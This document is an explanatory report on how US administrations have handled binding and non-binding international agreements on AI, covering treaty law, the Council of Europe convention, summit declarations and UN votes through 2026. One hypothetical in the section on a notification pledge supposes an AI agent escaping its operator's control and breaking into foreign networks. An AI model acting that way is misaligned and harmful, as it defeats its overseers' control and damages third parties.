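# How US administrations have treated binding international agreements on advanced AI

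## What makes an international agreement binding, and US practice on AI before 2021

Since 2019, governments have negotiated many international texts on artificial intelligence, including statements of principle, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and, in 2024, a treaty. The US position matters to all of them because American companies build many of the most capable general-purpose systems, usually called advanced or frontier AI. Successive administrations have sponsored some of these texts, signed others, and refused or voted against the rest.

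Most of the texts covered in this report are not legally binding. Signing a summit declaration creates no legal duty, so refusing to sign one is different from refusing a legal obligation. The United States has done the former far more often. In 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), in the American Journal of International Law, notes that the resolution sets out goals and principles but creates no rules. US legal obligations would have been the same if Washington had opposed it.

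### How to tell whether a text binds

Whether an international agreement is binding depends on what the governments intended. The State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), require the parties to intend their undertaking to be legally binding and governed by international law. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns negotiators that the United States has concluded memoranda of understanding that it regards as binding.

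The wording of a text is the best evidence of whether governments intend it to be binding. In a 2025 account of its practice for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, the United States said it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. It also objects to the phrase "non-binding agreement", because that use would weaken "agreement" as one of the few words that reliably distinguish binding texts from non-binding ones. A non-binding promise between governments is usually called a political commitment.

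The precision of an agreement's wording also helps determine whether it is binding. Under the federal rules, for example, a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is normally too vague to create an obligation. AI declarations contain much similarly vague language about trustworthy systems and shared benefits. But vague language can still be binding. The rules cite two very general articles of the UN Charter that bind because the states that wrote them meant them to.

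### The forms open to a president

Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties if two thirds of the senators present consent. Officials negotiate and sign the text, the Senate votes, and the president then ratifies it, which makes the United States a party. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

*International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report (Mulligan 2023), cites estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote required for an Article II treaty. They bind the United States under international law just as a treaty does. The president's authority to make them may come from a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The North American Free Trade Agreement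 was based on a statute, so majorities in both houses had to approve it. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was based on presidential power alone.

No court has defined which international agreements need Senate approval. The State Department weighs eight factors when deciding, including how far the agreement commits or endangers the nation as a whole, whether it needs new legislation, and how quickly the government wants it. The choice is narrowest in arms control, where a 1961 statute generally forbids the executive branch to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons except by treaty or with further legislation. That rule could well cover a binding cap on military AI, but probably not a promise to exchange warnings.

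The president needs nobody's consent to make a political commitment. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states made promises on borders and human rights that carried great political weight but no legal force. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that governments can usually end such commitments at once and face no legal sanction for ignoring them.

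In US practice, the agreements that are hardest to enter are not always the hardest to leave. A president who can make an agreement alone can also end it alone. If an agreement rests on a statute, that statute may limit withdrawal. The Constitution sets no procedure for leaving Article II treaties, and since the twentieth century presidents have normally withdrawn from them without asking the Senate. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he could. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the first Trump administration that Congress may not restrict treaty withdrawal. That opinion binds only the executive branch, and some scholars think it overstates the president's power.

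International law still requires a president who leaves a binding agreement to follow its terms, including any notice period. Congress can override a treaty in US law by passing a later statute, but according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, doing so would breach the United States' duty to its treaty partners.

### Signatures and UN votes

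Some agreements bind a state once it signs, but most modern treaties also require ratification, and a signature has only a modest effect until then. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it has made clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though the executive branch accepts much of it as customary law. A signatory can end this duty by sending a letter. In 2019 the first Trump administration notified the UN that the United States would not become a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed in 2013. The US signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention has the same limited effect.

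The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the UN Charter does not empower the UN General Assembly to enact rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. Through its resolutions, the Assembly can make recommendations to states and binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as the budget.

Governments vote against General Assembly resolutions mostly for political reasons, but there is also a legal one. Customary international law arises from general and consistent practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Mulligan notes that courts may treat unanimous or nearly unanimous Assembly declarations about international law as evidence of that belief. He also notes that a state that persistently objects to a new custom is not bound by it, and a no vote puts an objection on record. For AI this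 is a remote concern so far, because state practice is recent and varied, and a resolution that encourages good policy does not declare what the law already is.

### What Congress must be told

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after discovering that the executive branch had made military agreements without its knowledge. The Act originally covered only binding agreements. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended it to non-binding texts that could significantly affect US foreign policy, and to any others that the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about. Each month, the State Department must send congressional leaders and those committees the texts concluded the previous month, along with the legal authority for each. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

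The department has reported at least one non-binding instrument on AI, a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy," according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

But the exemptions matter a good deal for AI. The Act leaves out non-binding texts made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department will usually not submit UN or G20 texts, or records of the general outcome of senior officials' meetings, to Congress if the government publishes them within 30 days. Officials must put a binding oral agreement into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no such explicit requirement for an oral political commitment, so a promise made in conversation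 between two presidents could leave Congress with no text to read.

Compliance is inconsistent even where the duty to report is clear. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the State Department had reported 311 texts between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. Hollis counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding. Late reporting does not affect a text's validity.

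### One pledge in three forms

Suppose the United States promises to warn another government of any serious AI incident, such as an AI agent that escapes its operator's control and starts breaking into foreign networks. The promise could appear in a readout (one government's own published account of a meeting), an executive agreement, or an Article II treaty.

| | Readout | Executive agreement | Article II treaty |
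|---|---|---|---|
| Likely wording | "The leaders discussed timely warning of serious AI incidents." | "Each Party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning of an incident defined in the Annex." | The same sentence |
| Obligation | None; the other side may not even accept the account | Binding once in force | Equally binding, after Senate consent and ratification |
| Verification | None | Whatever the text provides | Whatever the text provides; the Senate may also demand reports or certifications from the president |
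| Exit | The president stops doing it | The president gives the notice that the text calls for | The same in modern practice, though Congress's role remains in dispute |
| Congress | Usually receives no separate report | Receives the text the month after signature | The Senate receives the text and votes on it |

The main legal difference is between the readout and the executive agreement. If the United States stayed silent after an incident, the other government could complain of bad faith under the readout, but of a breach of law under the executive agreement. An Article II treaty would add nothing to the international duty. Domestically, it would put a two-thirds Senate majority on record in favor and add any conditions the Senate required for its consent.

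No form of agreement includes verification automatically, so the negotiators have to write it in. That would be hard for this pledge, because the government that suffers the incident may be the only one that knows of it. Form does matter if the two sides want inspectors or permanent liaison officers. The United States holds that foreign personnel can have legal privileges and immunities only under a binding agreement, and that a duty to share costs also requires one.

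No form of agreement ensures by itself that the US government will learn of an incident inside a private company. A treaty can bind the government to share what it learns, but American courts will not enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes legislation to implement them. Unless a domestic law required companies to report incidents to the government, the United States could comply fully with the agreement and still have nothing to share.

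### The 1963 hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union made a binding agreement on emergency communication eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), whose main text is three paragraphs long, set up the Washington–Moscow hotline. Despite its modest title, it has the marks of a binding agreement. The two governments "have agreed", and each "shall" keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It entered into force when it was signed on June 20, without a Senate vote. The State Department included it in the official series of treaties and other international acts as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* (1963).

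An annex fixed the route of the telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as the backup. Each side was to give four sets of teleprinter equipment to the other. The Soviet Union would pay for the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States would pay for the line from Washington to London, and the two would split the cost of the line between London and Helsinki.

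The memorandum contains no inspection or withdrawal clause. Inspection was hardly needed, because either side could test the line by sending a message. The memorandum required only that both governments maintain the line, and neither had to use it, answer it or tell the truth on it. The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". The line still proved useful. The United States used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain the movements of its fleet, and it was used again during the 1973 war.

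A separate US-Soviet agreement of 1971 later required each government to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. The same distinction between maintaining a communication line and having to use it applies to the US-China incident channel of 2026.

### The first Trump administration and AI

The first Trump administration joined two main multilateral initiatives on AI, and neither created an obligation like the hotline's. In May 2019 it endorsed the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. All 36 members at the time adopted the principles, and six other countries signed up. The principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, robust and safe, and has someone accountable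 for it. They also call on governments to invest in research, support data and computing infrastructure, keep policy friendly to innovation, prepare workers and cooperate with other countries.

The principles are an OECD recommendation, which, unlike an OECD decision, does not bind members under the organization's founding convention. An OECD committee monitors what governments do with the principles, but it cannot penalize those that do nothing.

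The United States had helped to draft the OECD's AI principles. The administration liked them, probably because they required no new regulation and fitted its aims abroad. President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI had called for an international environment that would support American research and open markets to American companies. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's and described them as non-binding.

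Canada and France had promoted the Global Partnership on AI since 2018. The administration hesitated to join at first because it worried that such a body would burden innovation with regulation. The United States joined in May 2020, the last G7 country to do so, and the partnership began work that June with 15 founding members. Members were to support the OECD principles, take part in the partnership's governing bodies and contribute experts to working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialization. The groups could publish studies and run projects but could not make rules, so membership left the United States free to set its own AI policy. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to stand together against China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship.

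## The Biden administration, 2021 to January 2025: resolutions, declarations and one signed treaty

The Biden administration took part in far more international work on AI than its predecessor, but most of it was still non-binding. It joined a major summit declaration, wrote another on military AI, and led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. It also signed one treaty, a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which the United States has not ratified.

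### Two declarations in 2023

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that the developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop national policies to address them, but accepted that these policies might differ between countries. A government could therefore regulate advanced AI very lightly without breaking its commitments.

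The United States and Britain then each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models, and in April 2024 they signed a memorandum on working together. By the end of that year the institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies gave them access voluntarily.

The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023. The department published a revised version that November, when the first states endorsed it. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is nonbinding. Endorsing states should review the legality of military AI systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train the people who use them, and test the systems throughout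 their life cycles. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance.

The February draft also had a sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The final version left it out.

### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

On March 21, 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. According to AP's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024), 123 countries co-sponsored the American text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. China was a co-sponsor. American diplomats had spent more than three months negotiating it.

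Much of the resolution concerns access to AI, including how to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Interaksyon's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution* (2024) reported that it also encourages governments to protect human rights and personal data and to monitor AI for risks. Its most demanding passage, quoted by the IISD, a sustainable development institute, calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but the Assembly did not assign anyone to decide which systems those are.

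The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Excluding military AI probably made consensus easier, since the military powers didn't have to argue over weapons. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it in turn.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer there, so it helped negotiate the organization's framework convention on AI without a vote. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma signed the convention in Vilnius on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. The US State Department (2024) described it as a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

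In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the key phrase is that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to reach a given end. This is binding language, but it leaves the choice of measures to the party, and a state whose laws already suffice need change nothing. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who loses benefits. A party to the convention would need measures to ensure that:

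- the agency documents the system and how it uses it;
- the people affected get enough information to contest the decision, and can complain to a competent authority;
- someone assesses the system's risks to human rights repeatedly, and tests it before first use where appropriate.

Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, though it need not impose one. It must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention sets up no court.

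The most contentious issue was whether the convention should cover private companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf, with each government free to opt in to covering other companies. They did not want to promise what they had no legal power to deliver, since Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies and the administration's own rules applied to little beyond federal agencies. The January 2024 round ended in stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain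 threatened not to sign if the convention applied to private companies.

The United States largely got what it wanted. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, they need only "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and they must declare how they will do so. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. The United States made no declaration when it signed, but would have to make one if it ratified.

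The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the convention to cover security uses of AI, partly because governments that abuse human rights could not then join without accepting limits on those uses. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree. The final text does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defense altogether.

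Because of these exclusions, the convention does little to govern advanced AI. A company that trains a powerful model for sale is subject only to the looser duty on private actors. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups objected that most of the risk comes from the private sector, but they had little chance to press the point because governments kept them out of the drafting group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* blames the United States for shutting them out. Officials told Hoxtell that, after a series of leaks, private sessions were quicker and allowed franker discussion.

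The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on May 15, 2026. The Council of Europe lists the EU as the only party and the United States as a signatory. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists the same status as of its latest entry, in June 2026, and records signatures from 20 states and the EU. The convention therefore does not yet bind anyone, and once in force it will bind the United States only if Washington ratifies it.

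One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The convention's final clauses would make ratification awkward under any president, because the only reservation they permit lets a federal state limit its obligations in areas that belong to its constituent states. The Senate would have to find another way to exempt the United States from anything else. Leaving would be easier, since it requires three months' notice.

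Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, expects the US decision to influence other observer states, as the US decision on the Council's cybercrime convention did. Canada and Japan, which backed the US position on companies, have signed the AI convention but not ratified it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the order to fire to at least some of the systems that tell a president whether an attack is under way. The administration repeated the policy in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, and it encouraged Russia and China to make the same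 commitment.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to hold talks on AI risk. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. In September, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to do so.

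Two months later, Xi accepted a shorter version when he met Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary also included the point on nuclear weapons, according to Dawn.

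Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the readout would present the Lima statement as an agreement, but the readout uses the verb "affirmed". The United States reserves "agree" for binding texts, and nothing about the statement suggests either side meant to create a legal obligation.

The statement by Biden and Xi is also much narrower than the 2022 promise. It covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform it. An AI system could therefore analyze satellite data, warn of incoming missiles and recommend targets, and a president with a few minutes to respond could approve what it proposed. Both governments could still say that a human had decided. The statement does not define "human control" and has no procedure for checking it. Verification would be very difficult because each country would have to let a rival examine some of its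 most secret systems.

US domestic policy went further. In October 2024 the administration barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. In December Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense authorization act that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A later president cannot repeal that provision alone, but as a statement of policy in a US law, it creates no obligation to China.

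### Autonomous weapons

The administration opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In December 2021 the US delegation rejected a legally binding instrument there and proposed a non-binding code of conduct.

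The Biden administration argued that the law of war already governs every weapon, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. It also argued that new rules written before anyone understood the technology might forbid weapons that could reduce civilian casualties. In March 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that largely applied existing law to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, updated that January, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the situation.

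Supporters of a treaty thought that standard was far too flexible. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to conclude binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. That December, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views on these weapons. It was willing to keep discussing them but still opposed a treaty.

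### The argument over non-binding agreements

The best practical argument for non-binding agreements is speed. The General Assembly resolution took a few months. The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019 and opened one for signature in 2024, but in mid-2026 the treaty still lacked most of the ratifications it needed. Governments can also revise a political commitment as the technology changes, and can more easily get rivals to join one. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution, but took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe treaty.

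The Senate was a further obstacle, because a two-thirds vote for an AI treaty was very unlikely when Congress had not settled its own approach to regulating AI. But this obstacle did not apply to every binding agreement, since executive agreements do not need a Senate vote. Biden might have proposed a binding duty to warn China of AI accidents in that form, which Kennedy used for the 1963 hotline. A binding rule on nuclear command would have been harder, because the 1961 arms control statute might have applied to it.

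Sullivan made the diplomatic case in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a simple principle to build on. He distinguished this kind of work, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

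Critics reply that nobody can check such promises and that they lapse easily. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty have long argued that voluntary commitments are no substitute for law. The critics are right that nobody can check the Lima statement, but the same sentence in a treaty would have been just as hard to check unless the two sides had also agreed on inspections. The convention is easier to check because it provides for independent oversight and regular reports. But the United States would sign this binding agreement only after the other negotiators had loosened the rules on the companies that build most advanced AI.

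The critics' point about lapsing is stronger. As a starting point, the Lima statement was worth little unless someone built on it, and Biden and Xi issued it nine weeks before Biden left office. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, and Sullivan said he had none. Trump reached his own understanding with Xi on military AI in 2026, but the Lima statement did not require him to.

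## The second Trump administration, January 2025 to April 2026: the Paris refusal, the AI Action Plan and the United Nations

Three weeks after President Trump returned to office, the United States refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Over the next year it opposed most of the UN's work on AI, sometimes against nearly all of its allies. None of the texts it refused would have created a legal obligation. In the same period it signed several political commitments of its own, mostly about trade and technology.

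### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit on February 11, 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He mainly argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off".

Most of Vance's examples came from European law. American companies already had to deal with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms handle online content. Smaller firms faced heavy legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and some had blocked European users. Vance also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents, because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than startups. He therefore advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant firm asks for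 safety rules.

Vance also promised that the administration would keep American AI free of ideological bias and would not let anyone turn it into a tool of censorship. He said it would pursue a "pro-worker growth path" because he believed that AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

Vance's last theme was authoritarian states. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused some of them of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and promised to block such efforts. He also warned other governments against depending on these regimes' technology.

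Vance was open to some international rules, saying "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it. The administration was much less open to the idea in its later statements at the UN.

### The Paris declaration and the two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access and development. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada links AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides. Its priorities include making AI safe and trustworthy, avoiding market concentration, limiting AI's environmental impact and coordinating international governance. A note at the top restricts the statement to civil uses. The statement contains much less about catastrophic risks from advanced AI than the Bletchley Declaration does.

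ThePrint counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. Climate Action counted 61, probably because some signed later. China and India signed.

The statement was a non-binding political commitment. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) asks member states to approve an "NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

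Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The United States gave no comparable explanation. Judging by Vance's speech, it objected to the statement's emphasis on regulation and governance.

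### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which it presented as a roadmap for winning a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan sets policy for federal agencies and does not bind other governments. Its third part covers diplomacy and security.

The AI Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticizes the AI work of the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and others. It argues that too many of these efforts promote burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" at odds with American values. It also objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It does not recommend leaving any of these bodies. Instead, it instructs the State and Commerce Departments to use American influence within them to promote innovation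 and counter authoritarian influence, and it supports cooperation among "like-minded nations".

The plan relies more on exports than on diplomacy. It directs the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centers, models, software and applications. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would then help arrange sales to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warns that these countries will buy from America's rivals if the United States does not supply them.

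The plan also calls for countries in the alliance to keep advanced technology from American adversaries by adopting US export controls and not "backfilling", which means selling what American companies are barred from selling. If they refuse, it recommends using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It also proposes using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips have not reached prohibited countries.

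This part of the plan mentions treaties only once, when it recommends new export controls agreed among small groups of countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". It does not propose a treaty on advanced AI, or any agreement with China to limit the technology's risks.

But the plan acknowledges some of those risks, warning that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Its remedies are mostly domestic, such as government testing of models in partnership with their developers. For biosecurity, it also calls for allies to adopt screening of synthetic DNA orders, since customers could otherwise order from a foreign supplier after an American one turns them away.

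### The Security Council and the bioweapons proposal

Michael Kratsios, by then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the Security Council on September 24, 2025, saying that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under "centralized control and global governance" (Axios, 2025). According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that progress depends on free citizens and independent nations, and that broad regulation makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among what he considered ideological fixations that obstruct progress.

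Other speakers wanted the UN to do more. China supported a "central role" for it in AI governance. Denmark called for a cohesive global framework, and France warned that conflicting national rules would deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. Russia objected to the Security Council handling AI as a general subject but supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole.

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The NBC News report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* covered the proposal alongside Kratsios's speech.

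The convention is a binding treaty that bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one. Trump did not explain what data the AI system would analyze, who would run it or what would happen if it found a violation. Governments would have to agree on all of this, probably in a binding text if they wanted inspectors to enter laboratories.

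The proposal is compatible with Kratsios's position because it would use AI to enforce limits on weapons without limiting AI itself. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) made a similar distinction in October, calling UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" but predicting that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

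### Votes in the General Assembly

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy. The United States let the decision pass without a vote. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it forced a vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

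Six months later the United States forced a vote on the membership of the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on February 12, 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative, quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies.

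The panel's task is to publish an annual report that summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It has no power to regulate, so the vote did not exempt the United States from any duty. The vote also did not keep American experts off the panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity. IISD (2026) lists two American nominations among them.

The administration also opposed two resolutions on military AI in the autumn of 2025. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 166 states supported the first, on the implications of military AI for international security, and five opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Biden administration had voted for an earlier version in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the Trump administration argued that the new text "risks starting down" a path toward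 a global regime with authority over American forces. It offered to discuss military AI with other countries, but outside the UN.

The second resolution concerned the risks of using AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. The final vote on December 1 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The United States voted no, but it was less isolated than on the first resolution because every nuclear-armed state either opposed this one or abstained, as RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out.

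In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They also repeated their 2022 commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration thus reaffirmed a broader promise than Biden and Xi had made in Lima, while voting against a resolution on the same subject.

That statement also shows how governments object when they are worried about customary law. The three countries expressly denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to any new customary law. They made no such legal objection to the AI resolution, which suggests that their opposition was political.

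### New Delhi and A Coruña

Two summits in February 2026 produced further non-binding texts, and the United States endorsed one of them. At A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China declined. The Biden administration had endorsed the texts of the two previous summits in the series, in The Hague and Seoul.

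Two weeks later, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he repeated that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that bureaucracy and centralized control would keep the technology from improving people's lives. He told other governments that they could serve their people without joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or sacrificed national self-determination.

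The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration focused on access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation, which fit the administration's own program fairly well. It contained no binding rules and few concrete commitments on safety. The administration was evidently willing to sign a broad multilateral text on AI if it agreed with the contents.

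### What the administration signed with its allies

The administration preferred bilateral memoranda. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025 and similar ones with Japan and South Korea in October. The deals cover AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing. On AI, the governments said they intended to cooperate on research, promote exports and develop policies friendly to innovation. The British memorandum also provides for the two countries' AI testing institutes to work together on standards and on understanding the most advanced models.

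These memoranda are political commitments, which give little protection against one side suspending work. The United States soon paused work on the British one, in December 2025, because it was dissatisfied with progress in wider trade talks.

Also in December, the administration launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, with Japan, South Korea, Australia and other partners. India joined in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. In his speech there, Kratsios added several export programs, including loans from American agencies and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers who would help poorer countries use AI. All of these depend on American funding and policy, which a later administration could change.

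### The case against global governance

The administration's main argument was about sovereignty. Kratsios said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. After the vote on the scientific panel, Spain's representative replied that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The panel can only publish reports and the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, so the sovereignty argument is weaker here than it would be against a body that could impose rules on American companies. The administration's fear that these steps will lead to binding controls is harder to dismiss, although the United States could still refuse to join any treaty that followed.

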